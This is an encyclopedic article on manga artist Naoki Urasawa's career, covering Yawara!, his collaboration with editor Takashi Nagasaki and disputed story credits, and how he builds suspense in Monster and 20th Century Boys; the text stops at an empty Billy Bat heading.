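# Naoki Urasawa's manga career, from Yawara! and Monster to Pluto

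## Debut, magazine serials and the success of Yawara!

Naoki Urasawa is a Japanese manga artist born in 1960 in Fuchū, in western Tokyo. He made his name in the late 1980s with *Yawara!*, a comedy about a judo prodigy who would rather have an ordinary life, and later won readers abroad with long suspense stories, including *Monster*, *20th Century Boys* and *Pluto*. He also records rock albums and hosts a television programme about how other manga artists draw. By December 2021, his books had more than 140 million copies in circulation worldwide. Comic-Salon's *Naoki Urasawa* (2022), a biography from the Erlangen comics festival in Germany, gives a lower figure of "over 100 million books". *Yawara!* accounts for more than 30 million, roughly a fifth of the larger total.

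### How a magazine serial works

Almost all of this work first appeared in magazines, one chapter at a time. Japanese publishers sort their comics magazines by readership, and Urasawa has spent his career in seinen manga, comics for adult men. Most of his work ran in the Big Comic family of magazines, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Urasawa Naoki*. These magazines belong to the Tokyo publisher Shogakukan, and the two relevant here are the weekly *Big Comic Spirits* and the twice-monthly *Big Comic Original*. Each issue carries one chapter from each of several serials. Once a serial has enough chapters, the publisher reprints them as a book, called a volume or *tankōbon*.

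*Yawara!* ran from the 30th issue of 1986 to the 38th issue of 1993. Shogakukan collected its 331 chapters in 29 volumes, the first of which went on sale in April 1987, more than six years before the last chapter appeared. An artist who publishes a story this way can't easily go back and fix the beginning, and often doesn't know how long the story will be. Urasawa made the 1992 Olympics his heroine's goal without expecting the serial to last until 1992.

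A manga artist deals with the magazine through an editor employed by the publisher, who listens to the artist's ideas and says which ones the magazine is likely to accept. Some editors also help devise the plot, including Takashi Nagasaki, who became Urasawa's editor around the time of his debut.

### The debut

Urasawa had drawn since he was four but did not mean to do it for a living. At an Italian press conference covered in Bleeding Cool's *Naoki Urusawa Talks Pluto, 20th Century Boys & Career at Lucca 2023* (2023), he recalled assuming that professionals had to draw whatever the publisher demanded. So he took a degree in economics at Meisei University and looked for an ordinary job.

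In the usual account, Urasawa applied for a business post at Shogakukan and, out of curiosity, brought some of his manga. An editor at the boys' magazine *Weekly Shōnen Sunday* turned him away. The head editor of *Big Comic Original* happened to walk by, thought the drawings would suit *Big Comic Spirits*, and took him to that magazine's office. Urasawa entered its competition for new artists in 1982 and won with a short story called "Return". He started to think of manga as a profession only after that. According to Comic-Salon, he turned down a job offer from a toy manufacturer that year.

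At a press conference in Lucca in 2023, he told a rather different story. He had been showing his work to editors now and then, and one had told him it would never sell. "After 10 years", another took it to Big Comic, where he stood for an hour listening to the staff praise it. A week later they telephoned to ask for more. He put on a record, listened in silence for twenty minutes and told his parents he would like to try to become a manga artist. This version doesn't mention a job application, and its ten years, counted back from the prize, would begin when he was twelve. His remarks were interpreted into Italian and published from a revised English transcript, so some details may be wrong, and the older account is probably the safer guide to the order of events. In both versions, he had not planned on a manga career, and the enthusiasm of Big Comic's editors surprised him into it.

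The dates also vary by source. Some lists put "Return" in 1981 and others in 1982, most likely because he drew it in one year and won the prize in the next. He then worked as an assistant to the manga artist Toshio Nobe and made his professional debut in 1983 with "Beta!!", in a special issue devoted to the long-running thriller *Golgo 13*. SF Encyclopedia also gives 1983 for his debut, but Comic-Salon gives 1984, the year his first short serial, *Dancing Policeman*, began.

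### In Otomo's orbit

Urasawa's work in these years looked much like that of Katsuhiro Otomo, the artist of *Akira*, whose detached short stories had changed the look of manga in the 1970s. The critic Fusanosuke Natsume made this case in a 2004 essay, available in English from The Comics Journal as *Urasawa Naoki*. Natsume calls the early stories a "spitting image" of Otomo in their drawing, sensibility and aims. His examples are two men talking on a bench in "N・A・S・A", the way a man runs in "Crash Dance", and the children in *Pineapple Army* (1985–1988), Urasawa's first long serial. He also finds Otomo's "dry cruelty" in them, along with a crowd of everyday faces, each with its own character.

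Natsume has also said that before university Urasawa was influenced by Shinji Nagashima and by Osamu Tezuka's work of the 1970s, and that he turned to Otomo in 1979. Films influenced Urasawa even earlier. As a boy he drew a comic about a rich child who falls down a hole and finds an underground civilisation that plans to enslave the people above. At Lucca he traced it to two bleak French films he had seen, *Le Trou* and *The Wages of Fear*.

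Natsume saw an entertainer's skills in the early stories that Otomo lacked. Urasawa could draw charming young women, such as the policewoman Mizuhara in *Dancing Policeman*, and he had a knack for cutting away from a scene just before it made the reader cry. His next serial depended on these skills. Natsume thinks Urasawa broke free of Otomo's influence with that serial and *Master Keaton*, which he drew at the same time.

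### Yawara!

In *Naoki Urasawa* (Osmond, 2019), an interview held during an exhibition of his work in London, Urasawa says that *Yawara!* started as a joke. He had gone to his editor with an idea for a medical story, which later grew into *Monster*. The editor worried about the trouble such a subject could cause and looked stern throughout the meeting. Urasawa knew that the editor lit up when he talked about baseball, so he joked that he could always write something about women's judo, and the editor looked up "with that sparkle in his eyes". Urasawa scribbled down the characters and the story in about half an hour, before the meeting was over.

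The heroine is Yawara Inokuma, a schoolgirl whose grandfather Jigoro, a judo master and five-time national champion, has trained her in secret since early childhood. He wants her to win Olympic gold, but she wants a boyfriend and a normal life. She avoids judo whenever she can, though over the years she comes to see why he loves it. Sayaka Honami, a spoiled heiress who has dominated every sport she has tried, becomes her rival. Matsuda, a reporter on a sports paper, sets out to make Yawara a star and then has to reconcile that with his feelings for her.

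Urasawa meant *Yawara!* as a parody of Ikki Kajiwara, the writer of *Star of the Giants*, a baseball epic in which a fierce father drills his son into a great pitcher. Many readers took it seriously. Urasawa said the scenes of victory and defeat "were really supposed to be funny", but people found them touching, and he didn't know what to do about it. Some of his earlier fans and colleagues thought he had sold out with a comedy about a cute girl.

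Urasawa was lucky with the timing. Women's judo was not at all popular in 1986, but it became a demonstration sport at the 1988 Seoul Olympics and a full medal event at Barcelona in 1992, so Yawara's fictional goal became a real one while the serial was running. Toho released a live-action film in April 1989. That October, Madhouse began a 124-episode animated television series, in which each episode ended with a count of the days left until Barcelona. Ryoko Tamura (later Ryoko Tani), a Japanese teenager, won a silver medal at those Games. She was close to Yawara in age, build and ability, and the Japanese press called her "Yawara-chan", a nickname she still had eight years later. The manga ended in 1993. A 1996 television special finished the animated story and moved its Olympics to Atlanta.

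The success of *Yawara!* led to a side project, *Jigoro!*, a single volume about the grandfather from the series. Urasawa told Silverman, in *Naoki Urasawa*, that it was one of his favourites among his own books. After the *Yawara!* animation, he asked to see the scripts for every later adaptation of his work.

In an interview around the time of *Monster*, Urasawa said he had drawn *Yawara!* "just to test my skill". The remark struck Natsume, who saw him as a strategist. In Natsume's view, Urasawa always had something darker to express but knew he first needed practice, and then enough standing with publishers, to turn it into popular entertainment, which took about ten years. This theory fits the order of the serials and the medical pitch of 1986, which shows that he had the darker story in mind from the start. It fits less well with Urasawa's own account that he suggested judo to cheer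 up an unhappy editor. He probably came on the subject by accident and made it an experiment afterwards. He also made the remark about testing his skill after the experiment had worked.

### Happy! and the six deadlines

*Happy!*, which followed in the same weekly in 1993 and ran for six years and 23 volumes, is also about a girl in a sport, but she has a different reason to play. Miyuki Umino turns professional at tennis to pay off an enormous debt that her brother has left to gangsters. Yawara could quit judo and only hurt the feelings of the grandfather who pesters her, while Miyuki has to win. Silverman groups the two as Urasawa's "sweeter" serials, which is fair in comparison with *Monster*, but the debt makes *Happy!* the harsher of the two. Natsume thought he was probably the wrong reader for both.

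From 1986, Urasawa drew one serial for the weekly *Spirits* and another for the twice-monthly *Original* at the same time. He had about six deadlines a month and said his only time off was for sleeping and eating. *Yawara!* overlapped first with *Pineapple Army* and then with *Master Keaton*. His editors brought in outside writers for those two series because they were worried that he was still in his twenties. *Happy!* overlapped with *Master Keaton* and then with *Monster*. The five serials he began between 1985 and 1994 fill 96 volumes, and he had finished them all by the end of 2001.

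Urasawa said at Lucca that he was glad to be done with weekly work when *Happy!* ended in 1999. But an idea came to him as soon as he relaxed, and he faxed some sketches to his editor. The magazine announced *20th Century Boys* on the last page of *Happy!*, and he returned to a weekly schedule while *Monster* was still running.

His pace dropped later. *Pluto* filled eight volumes in five and a half years, where *Monster* had filled 18 in seven. *Asadora!* began in *Spirits* in 2018 and comes out irregularly. Anime Explained's *Naoki Urasawa Works on His Second Manga For the Decade* (2026) reports a little over 70 chapters by March 2026, a fraction of what *Yawara!* reached in about the same time. But in 2026 he again took on a second serial. In *Monster's Naoki Urasawa to Launch New Manga Series on August 12*, Loo reported the announcement of *The Final Manga Classroom*, which the magazine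 advertised with the phrase "In an era when AI does everything".

### The serials and their prizes

The table leaves out short works and sequels of a volume or two.

| Serial | Years | Magazine | Volumes | Major prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pineapple Army* | 1985–1988 | Big Comic Original | 8 | |
| *Yawara!* | 1986–1993 | Big Comic Spirits | 29 | Shogakukan 1989 |
| *Master Keaton* | 1988–1994 | Big Comic Original | 18 | |
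| *Happy!* | 1993–1999 | Big Comic Spirits | 23 | |
| *Monster* | 1994–2001 | Big Comic Original | 18 | Japan Media Arts Excellence 1997; Tezuka Osamu 1999; Shogakukan 2000 |
| *20th Century Boys* | 1999–2006 | Big Comic Spirits | 22, plus 2 as *21st Century Boys* | Kodansha 2001; Shogakukan 2002; Japan Media Arts Excellence 2002; Eisner 2011 and 2013 |
| *Pluto* | 2003–2009 | Big Comic Original | 8 | Tezuka Osamu 2005; Japan Media Arts Excellence 2005 |
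| *Billy Bat* | 2008–2016 | Morning (Kodansha) | 20 | Lucca 2012; Max & Moritz 2014; Harvey 2026 |
| *Asadora!* | from 2018 | Big Comic Spirits | 9 by November 2024 | Lucca 2021 |
| *The Final Manga Classroom* | from 2026 | Big Comic Original Zōkan | | |

Urasawa told Osmond that a commercially minded artist would just continue a hit, whereas he tends to end a story at about twenty volumes. The volume counts support this, and only *Yawara!* ran much longer.

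The publisher Shogakukan has given the Shogakukan Manga Award since 1956, and by 2010 it came with a bronze statuette and a million yen (Loo, 2010, *55th Shogakukan Manga Award Winners Announced*). Each award is for works of the previous year, which is why *Monster*'s is listed under both 2000 and 2001. *Monster* won the 46th award, according to iiab.live's *Shogakukan Manga Award*. The first award covered 1955, so the 46th covered 2000, and the ceremony would have followed early in 2001. The awards for *Yawara!* (1989 or 1990) and *20th Century Boys* (2002 or 2003) also appear under two years, and the table uses the earlier year throughout.

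All three of those winners had run in Shogakukan's own magazines, so the Kodansha Manga Award for *20th Century Boys* is perhaps the greater compliment, since it came from a rival publisher. The Tezuka Osamu Cultural Prize, which the newspaper Asahi Shimbun runs in memory of Tezuka, is independent of both publishers. *Pluto* won its grand prize over eight other finalists, and Spurgeon (2005) noted in *Tezuka Cultural Awards Announced* that Urasawa was the only artist to have won it twice. The Japan Media Arts Festival gave Excellence Awards to three of his serials, and its jury's reasons concern how he holds the reader's attention. Japan Media Arts Festival's *1st Manga Division Excellence Award* praises the plotting of *Monster* and its "sense of lurking danger", and Japan Media Arts Festival's *20th Century Boys* praises the skill that keeps a huge cast from confusing anyone.

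Recognition abroad came later, and recently it has included honours for Urasawa's career as a whole. *20th Century Boys* twice won the Eisner Award, one of the main American comics prizes, for the best US edition of Asian material. The Angoulême festival in France gave Urasawa its Fauve Special Award and a special prize for mystery in 2018, and he received the Max & Moritz lifetime achievement award in Erlangen in 2022.

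Urasawa's newest prize went to *Billy Bat*, a serial that had finished ten years earlier. It follows a comic artist who fears he has copied his cartoon bat from someone else. Urasawa told Osmond in 2019 that he was slightly worried a major film or animation studio might take offence at it, and it had no English edition until June 2026. Within months, the first English volume won Best New Manga at the American Manga Awards and then, as Pierce (2026) reported in *Naoki Urasawa and Takashi Nagasaki’s Billy Bat Wins Best Manga*, the Harvey Award for Best Manga, against five other nominees. Comics professionals choose the Harveys by popular vote, according to Publishers Weekly's *37th Harvey Awards Highlight Indie Publishers*, and Grunenwald (2026), in *NYCC '26*, places the ceremony at New York Comic Con on 9 October. Urasawa drew *Billy Bat* and shares the prize with Nagasaki, who worked with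 him on the story and is also credited on the book.

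## Takashi Nagasaki and the question of who wrote what

Takashi Nagasaki was a magazine editor when he met Urasawa and now shares prizes with him as an author. Born in Sendai in 1956, he joined Shogakukan in 1980 and worked on Takao Saito's *Golgo 13*. As editor of its special issues, he could fill some pages as he liked, and he gave some to Urasawa.

Kawamata (2008), in *Preliminary Research on Manga Content Development*, a case study compiled from Japanese interviews and television programmes, describes the first meeting between Urasawa and Nagasaki. Urasawa suggested a story about a man who wakes up as Ultraman, a television superhero with a three-minute limit, and dies three minutes later. Nagasaki loved the idea, but the rights to Ultraman cost too much, so they came up with something similar, which became "Beta!!". A year later Nagasaki told Urasawa that he had ability but was rather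 plain, and offered him enough small jobs to turn professional. Nagasaki has since said that he didn't expect Urasawa to become a hitmaker.

In July 1999 Nagasaki became editor-in-chief of *Big Comic Spirits*. *20th Century Boys* began there the same year, so for a while he was running the magazine and helping to plot one of its main serials. He left Shogakukan in 2001 to go freelance, which Kawamata calls unusual for a manga editor in Japan. Since then he has written novels, film scripts and serials for other artists. Many of these appeared under the pen names Richard Woo, Keishi Edogawa or Garaku Toshusai, which makes it harder to work out who wrote what. He explained that he had never meant to become famous as an author, so any pen name would do.

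### What an editor adds to a chapter

Manga editors traditionally got no credit. In Rumic World's *Kazuhiko Torishima, former editor-in-chief of Weekly Shonen Jump*, a translated conversation between two veteran editors, Katsuya Shirai said that editors used to be *kuroko*, the black-clad stagehands whom kabuki audiences are meant to ignore. Shirai, the founding editor-in-chief of *Spirits*, was reluctant even to let artists thank him in an afterword. He remembered pitching ideas to Fujiko F. Fujio, who listened without reacting and later quietly used them. So the lack of an editor's name on an old manga is poor evidence that the artist came up with it alone.

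Nagasaki has worked with Urasawa as an editor, a producer, a story co-producer and a co-author, and these jobs overlap a good deal. An editor talks through the plot, reads the storyboards and asks for changes. A producer, a term borrowed from film and music, also plans and promotes the project, which affects a chapter mostly through the choice of what to make. A story co-producer invents events, and so helps decide what happens in a chapter and where it stops. A co-author may do the same work but is credited as one of the book's writers.

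Kawamata's account of the two men's routine in the 2000s shows how hard it is to separate these jobs. They began each chapter with a meeting, where each brought his own outline and they developed the story by arguing. Urasawa then spent about two days on the storyboards, which are rough pages with dialogue, and sent them to Nagasaki. Next, Urasawa and his assistants drew the finished pages. Nagasaki sometimes asked for corrections even after Urasawa had started inking.

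When neither he nor Nagasaki would give way, Urasawa said, they looked for a third option that both could accept. He compared Nagasaki to a compass, because an artist absorbed in drawing loses sight of everything else. Shirai thinks an editor should ultimately be a "representative of the readers". Urasawa sees Nagasaki as jointly responsible for the work, rather than as a readers' representative or a sympathetic friend. Nagasaki similarly calls an editor a manga artist who doesn't draw, though he adds that the manga belongs to the person who draws it.

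Urasawa helped plot the stories he made with Nagasaki, as well as drawing them. He describes himself as having a producer in his head who gives orders to the artist. In plot meetings the producer agrees to all sorts of unreasonable things, and the artist only finds out what he has to draw at the storyboard stage. One example was robots, which Urasawa claims he can't draw.

### The credits from *Pineapple Army* to *Asadora!*

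Kazuya Kudo is the credited writer of *Pineapple Army*. The hero, Jed Goshi, is a Japanese-American Vietnam veteran in New York who teaches people to fight but won't act as a bodyguard. In the first story, he teaches a dead police officer's four little girls, who end up holding off the mafia with machine guns. Thompson (2012), in *Jason Thompson's House of 1000 Manga*, compared the series with *Golgo 13*, for which Kudo also wrote. Both consist mostly of separate stories drawn from current events, but a *Golgo 13* story averages about 100 pages and a *Pineapple Army* chapter has about 32. Thompson found the short chapters rushed and full of explanation, with up to twelve panels on a page, and ranked *Pineapple Army* last among Urasawa's translated series.

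But the idea for the series came from Nagasaki, as Urasawa told Silverman in 2012. Urasawa found the premise difficult and tried to add some humour. So at least three people shaped the story, but only Kudo was credited with it. This wasn't necessarily unfair, since Kudo still had to turn the premise into eight volumes of plots.

*Monster* was a bigger change. According to Kawamata, Nagasaki and Urasawa created everything together for the first time, from the characters to the setting. Nagasaki had learned about the producer's side of editing from Saito, who told him to put his name on the work and take responsibility for it. Nagasaki's name appeared on Urasawa's books in these years, but under vague headings such as "cooperation" or "produce", and he wasn't named as a co-author until *Pluto*.

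| Work | Story credit |
|---|---|
| *Pineapple Army* | Kazuya Kudo |
| *Master Keaton*, 1988–1994 | Hokusei Katsushika |
| *Master Keaton*, 2011–2012 edition | Katsushika and Nagasaki (volumes 1–5); Katsushika and Urasawa (volumes 6–12) |
| *Monster* | Urasawa, with Nagasaki as story co-producer |
| *20th Century Boys* | Urasawa, with Nagasaki as story co-producer |
| *Pluto* | Urasawa and Nagasaki, after Osamu Tezuka |
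| *Billy Bat* | Urasawa and Nagasaki |
| *Master Keaton Remaster* | Nagasaki |
| *Asadora!* | Urasawa |

Nagasaki's credits appear to grow steadily more prominent down the table until *Asadora!*. Part of that probably reflects a change in what Shogakukan was willing to print, since he was already inventing characters for *Monster* nine years before he was credited as an author on *Pluto*. The credits for *Another Monster*, a 2002 companion novel that the two men wrote together, are a joke. They attribute the book to Urasawa and an invented reporter called Werner Weber, and list Nagasaki as the translator.

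### Who wrote *Master Keaton*?

*Master Keaton* is the hardest of these cases, because the credited writer and the artist both have a claim to the same stories. Taichi Hiraga-Keaton, the son of a Japanese zoologist and an Englishwoman, investigates insurance claims for Lloyd's of London. He studied archaeology at Oxford, then taught survival skills in the SAS, a British army special forces unit. He would rather dig in the Danube basin, where he believes an unknown European civilisation began. Most of his cases take only a few chapters. The Publishers Weekly review "Master Keaton" found him as charming "skinning a muskrat in the Taklamakan Desert" as when his daughter teases him. The series had more than 20 million copies in circulation by 2014.

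During the original run of *Master Keaton*, Shogakukan credited the story to Hokusei Katsushika and the art to Urasawa. Katsushika was a pen name of Hajime Kimura, who had also written for *Golgo 13*, so both of Urasawa's early writers had worked on a series that Nagasaki had edited. Thompson, writing in 2012, still counted *Master Keaton* among the stories Urasawa drew for other authors.

Urasawa described it very differently to Osmond in 2019. He said the character was his idea and that he was originally meant to write the stories too, but the editors hired outside writers. Their work "didn't really satisfy what I had envisioned", so the team held separate story meetings and based the episodes on those. Then the editors changed, the close meetings stopped, and Urasawa took the lead. He said that he alone devised all the stories in the last two volumes.

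The credits in the 2011–2012 edition fit this account well. Shogakukan collected the 144 chapters in twelve thicker volumes, crediting Katsushika with Nagasaki on the first five and with Urasawa on the rest. If the volumes are about equal in length, the switch comes after about 60 chapters, around the beginning of 1991. Nagasaki may well have been the editor who left, though he is usually described as overseeing Urasawa's work continuously from the debut.

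But the new credits don't independently confirm Urasawa's story. They appeared 17 years after the serial ended, when he and Nagasaki were famous, and Kawamata's 2008 list of his works still credits only Katsushika. Katsushika had died in 2004 and could not object to the new credits or to what Urasawa said in 2019. None of these accounts includes his side, and he might have remembered the story meetings as other people rewriting his scripts.

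It also isn't clear which two volumes Urasawa meant. The last two volumes of the original edition contain 16 chapters, including the closing story in Romania, while the last two of the later edition would contain about 24. Katsushika's name stays on the covers of both editions. If Urasawa is right, Katsushika is credited with stories he did not write, perhaps because a contract gave him credit for the whole series.

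The English edition adds to the confusion. In a 2014 press release carried by SciFi Japan, Viz, the American publisher, said that Urasawa had "created and drawn" the series and had "coproduced" the story with Katsushika and Nagasaki. This presented Urasawa as the creator rather than a hired artist. Anime News Network's *Master Keaton (GN 10)* (2016) credits the story of the tenth volume to Katsushika and Nagasaki, whereas the Japanese edition credits Katsushika and Urasawa. The listing went up more than three months before the book came out and is probably a mistake. When Osmond asked Urasawa why he had story credits only on the later volumes, Urasawa explained why without disputing the premise.

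Most likely, Urasawa invented Keaton, Katsushika wrote for the series at least in its early years, and Nagasaki helped rework the plots in meetings. Urasawa's claim to the ending is specific and plausible, but the only evidence for it is his word. For the chapters in between, nobody has published the scripts or meeting notes that would show who thought of what.

### The sequel

Urasawa and Nagasaki brought the character back in *Master Keaton Remaster*, set twenty years later. It ran irregularly in *Big Comic Original* from March 2012 to August 2014 and filled one volume. Urasawa gave Silverman two reasons for the revival. The first was that "contractual obligations", which he did not specify, had made it difficult to tell the original story the way he wanted. The second was that he wanted to cheer up survivors of the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, who had told him when he visited the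 affected areas how much they had always liked Keaton.

Anime News Network's *Master Keaton Remaster (manga)* credits Nagasaki with the story and Urasawa only with the art, which is surprising given the first of these reasons. Other lists credit them as co-authors. Urasawa may have cared more about choosing his collaborators than about receiving a story credit.

### Choosing an editor

He had argued for that choice in public. In November 2006 he and Nagasaki held a discussion at Kyoto Seika University, which had recently opened a manga department. ComiPress' *Naoki Urasawa Talks about Relationship between Mangaka and Editors* translates a *Kobe Shimbun* newspaper report on the discussion. Urasawa said that artists don't realise how important editors are. He thought it was extremely difficult to steer a weekly serial without someone who could look at it objectively. But if he built a good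 relationship with an editor, the publisher would eventually transfer that editor. He found it odd that a company's convenience should affect the art, and he wanted artists to be able to choose their editors.

ComiPress reports that the arrangement had bothered Urasawa for over a decade, which goes back to about the end of *Master Keaton*, where a change of editors had broken up his story meetings. The article isn't entirely reliable on dates (it has *Master Keaton* running from 1994 to 2002), but the complaint fits what he told Osmond thirteen years later. When Nagasaki went freelance, Shogakukan could no longer transfer him, which solved the problem for the two of them. This solution seems less workable for a beginner, who has no hits to bargain with and might not find an editor who chooses them in return.

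The newspaper credited Nagasaki with bringing the idea of a producer into manga. "I wouldn't call myself a 'producer,' but...", he said with a bitter smile, and described the workload as the same as an editor's. He and Urasawa rarely met outside work, and he thought the relationship would go bad if they did.

He has been just as modest about writing. In a 2017 lecture he compared the writer of a manga to a scriptwriter and the editor to a producer, and said that the artist does everything else: directing, acting, camerawork and music. He thinks a manga's success depends on the artist, because a good artist can make a hit out of a boring script, while one who can't compose a page will ruin a good script. He says he learned from Saito that readers forgive poor drawing if the composition is good.

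This is generous to Urasawa, but it doesn't settle who wrote what, because a script can matter less to a manga's sales than the drawing does and still contain most of its plot. Nagasaki also seems to guard his scripts more closely than the lecture implies. He takes on work on the condition that nobody changes the story, unless someone offers him a good suggestion. In his meetings with Urasawa, by contrast, both men arrived with a plot and neither could count on keeping it.

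In 2009 Urasawa and Nagasaki gave a joint interview to the *Daily Yomiuri* about *Billy Bat*, which they had started the year before. Loo's *Naoki Urasawa, Editor Discuss Latest Work, Billy Bat* mentions that they discussed how their collaboration differed on the new serial, but doesn't describe the difference. Kawamata's description of their working week dates from before *Billy Bat* and may not apply to it.

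Their separate work is a better guide to what each can do without the other. Nagasaki has kept serials going with many other artists, including *Himiko*, about an ancient Japanese queen, which he has written for Mariko Nakamura since 2018. Urasawa began *Asadora!* without him the same year. An editor at *Spirits* presumably helps with it uncredited, as editors traditionally did. But Nagasaki had been a credited co-author for fifteen years by then and had no obvious reason to hide his involvement, so *Asadora!* probably best shows how Urasawa runs a long mystery without him.

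## How Urasawa builds suspense, from Monster to Asadora!

A writer creates suspense by raising a question and delaying the answer. In a whodunit, readers usually don't learn who the culprit is until the end, when the detective explains. Most of the serials Urasawa has drawn since 1994 involve murders, but he told Osmond that he doesn't like traditional guess-who-did-it stories, where the detective finishes by "going on and on about it".

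Urasawa uses the word "mystery" for any situation that makes people want to know more, including a chance meeting between a man and a woman. By this definition *Yawara!* is a mystery too, since readers wanted to know whether its heroine would ever come to like judo. The definition is too broad to sort books into genres, but it fits the way Urasawa works because it lets him start from something that puzzles him, before he has a crime or a solution.

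*20th Century Boys* began like that. Urasawa was in the bath when he heard a United Nations speaker say on television that without "them" the world would not have reached the twenty-first century. He wondered who "they" were and wrote the idea down as soon as he could, he told David Cirone in *Naoki Urasawa – Interview with creator of Monster, 20th Century Boys* (2019). He pictured these unknown people appearing before a cheering crowd, and the T. Rex song "20th Century Boy" started playing in his head.

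### Plotting without a plan

Urasawa told Cirone that he begins a serial by imagining a film trailer for the whole story. He works on the trailer in his head until he is so excited that he has to write the story. Then he looks for a place to start, which usually becomes the first chapter. He doesn't plan the rest. He follows the story wherever it "wants to go next", and a scene from the trailer may turn up five years later. He said he could never keep a serial going for five to seven years if everything went according to plan, because he needs it to surprise him. In 2009, he had similarly told the *Daily Yomiuri* that he didn't think too far ahead.

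Urasawa's trailer comes before the story, whereas a studio cuts one from an existing film. He therefore has the striking scenes before he knows what they mean, and has to work out the explanation as his readers follow along. He claims not to think about those readers very much, and hopes that if he is having fun, they will be too. Not thinking about them was probably easier with Nagasaki, his "compass", arguing over the plot with him before each chapter.

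Magazine serialization also adds to the suspense. When Urasawa was young, Japanese television showed *The Great Escape* in two parts, and the first ended as the digging began. He spent the week imagining what the prisoners might do. He thinks a gap between chapters gives a story "a chance" to grow in this way, and that people who binge-watch a series, as he admits doing with *The Walking Dead*, don't have time to wonder.

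If he is right, the delays have less effect on people who read his serials as books. *Monster* ran for seven years in Japan, while Viz published all 18 volumes in English in under three, and a new reader can now finish it in a week or two. Such a reader is also more likely to remember a clue from the second volume and notice if nothing comes of it.

### Monster

In *Monster*, Kenzo Tenma, a Japanese brain surgeon in Düsseldorf, has a promising career and is engaged to the hospital director's daughter. One night the director orders him to leave a boy with a gunshot wound to the head and operate on the mayor instead. Tenma refuses, as School Library Journal's *The Perfect Edition* recounts in its review of the first volume. The boy, Johan, survives, but the mayor dies, and Tenma loses his fiancée and his prospects. Then someone murders the director and several doctors who opposed Tenma, and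 Johan and his twin sister disappear.

Near the beginning, Urasawa reveals who committed these murders, rather than keeping Tenma as the obvious suspect until the final chapter, as a whodunit might. Years after the murders, Tenma follows a missing patient to a construction site, where Johan, now a young man, shoots the patient in front of him. Johan tells Tenma he would never harm the man who saved his life. From then on, the suspense comes from wondering what made Johan a killer and whether Tenma, whose job is to save lives, will kill him.

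Urasawa delays both answers for most of the 18 volumes. Tenma traces Johan to Kinderheim 511, an East German orphanage that conducted psychological experiments on children, but that discovery only leads to older secrets in Czechoslovakia. Meanwhile, a federal police inspector, Lunge, hunts Tenma for Johan's crimes. Here the suspense comes from readers knowing that Lunge is chasing the wrong man. The critic Carl Kimlinger admired this balance between "deliberate misinformation" and clear warnings of the danger to the characters.

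The premise of *Monster* comes from *The Fugitive*, a 1960s American television series about a doctor on the run for a murder he didn't commit. Urasawa saw it when he was about eight. Its hero searches for the real killer to clear his name. Tenma has a further reason to pursue Johan, who would be dead if Tenma had obeyed the hospital director. Urasawa set the story in Germany partly because German medicine had strongly influenced Japan's, and partly because he wanted to include neo-Nazis.

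Urasawa told Osmond that his publisher tried to stop him from making *Monster* and was "adamant that it just wouldn't do well". He didn't say when, but it may have been in 1986, when his medical pitch worried his editor, or just before the serial began in 1994, when he had already made *Yawara!* and was harder to refuse. *Monster* now has more than 20 million copies in circulation.

Urasawa also slows the story down for meals. At Lucca, according to Bleeding Cool, he said he sometimes stops drawing to ask how many hours a character has gone without food, and that he made sure people ate even during the dramatic events of *Monster*. These scenes postpone the next disaster and give readers time to grow fond of the people it will happen to.

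### 20th Century Boys

In 1969 a boy called Kenji and his friends build a hideout in an empty field. They invent a symbol for it and write a "Book of Prophecy", in which villains try to destroy the world and the boys save it. By 1997 Kenji is running a convenience store and looking after his sister's baby, Kanna. An old friend dies, apparently by suicide, and Kenji comes across a cult that uses the boys' symbol. Its leader calls himself Friend, and events in the news have begun to match the book.

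*20th Century Boys* is much closer to a whodunit than *Monster* is. Friend must be somebody who knew the boys, so the suspects are Kenji's old classmates, and the clues are childhood memories that nobody can fully recall. Urasawa told Osmond that about a tenth of the story is autobiographical. The critics Jason Thompson and Tom Speelman have suggested that he was also thinking of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult.

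Urasawa keeps the question open partly by jumping in time. The story moves from the boys' childhood to 1997, from the last night of 2000 to 2014, and from there to the third year of a new "Friend Era". Each jump creates a new gap before he has filled the old one. On "Bloody New Year's Eve" in 2000, Kenji climbs into a giant robot with a bomb. The story then skips to 2014, when the public believes that Friend saved the world that night. A schoolgirl, Kyoko, picks the event for a history assignment more or less at random, and readers learn what happened as she does.

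Urasawa is known for the faces he draws, but in this serial he keeps the most important one, Friend's, in shadow or behind a mask. The other characters and the readers can only go by what Friend does. Elsewhere, Urasawa uses faces to show that a character is holding something back. He told Osmond that he watches actors such as Robert De Niro for the difference between what is happening in a scene and what the person wants to say, and he draws expressions even in his rough storyboards. He has advised art students to take drama classes before they try manga.

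### The girl at the curtain

One scene from the first chapter shows how long Urasawa can delay an answer, and how little of that answer he may know himself. A young woman pulls back a curtain and sees a giant robot outside. Urasawa doesn't explain who she is, what year it is or whose robot it might be before he cuts to Kenji's shop in 1997, where a baby is crying. The baby is the same person as the young woman, but nothing on the page connects the two scenes, and no reader could recognise her from the baby's face.

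A robot appears on New Year's Eve 2000 and seems to be the answer, but it turns out to be a balloon with mechanical limbs, built to spread a virus, and Kanna is still a small child. After the jump to 2014, she is a teenager and the new heroine, so readers can start to guess who the woman at the curtain was. The story reaches the scene more than 200 chapters after first showing it, a wait of about five years for magazine readers.

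Urasawa told Cirone that the curtain came from his imaginary trailer. While working on it, he heard a baby crying in a convenience store next door (he may mean a real shop or the one in the story) and added the baby. He didn't yet know that the baby and the woman were the same person. "After I illustrated the baby a few times, it hit me", he said. The story is neat and he told it twenty years later, so he may have polished it. If it is accurate, he started drawing the scene without knowing the solution to its mystery and found it as he drew.

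### The song

About two years into the serial, Urasawa ended a chapter with two giant robots facing each other in Tokyo. He planned to have them wreck the city in the next chapter, but after seeing the attacks of 11 September 2001 on television, he couldn't bring himself to draw it. Instead, he handed in a chapter in which Kenji does almost nothing but sing. Urasawa called it a tribute to the victims, and the London exhibition hung the two chapters side by side.

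Urasawa's accounts differ slightly. He told Osmond that he had planned the battle for the following week, but told Cirone that he had already delivered a chapter in which the robots level the tall buildings of Shinjuku. Since he also told Cirone that he no longer had the heart to draw the scene, he had probably delivered only the stand-off.

Readers who had waited a week for a fight got a song instead. Urasawa had no fixed outline, which made the song easier to fit in. It later becomes an anthem for people resisting Friend, though it might have become one even without the attacks.

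### Billy Bat

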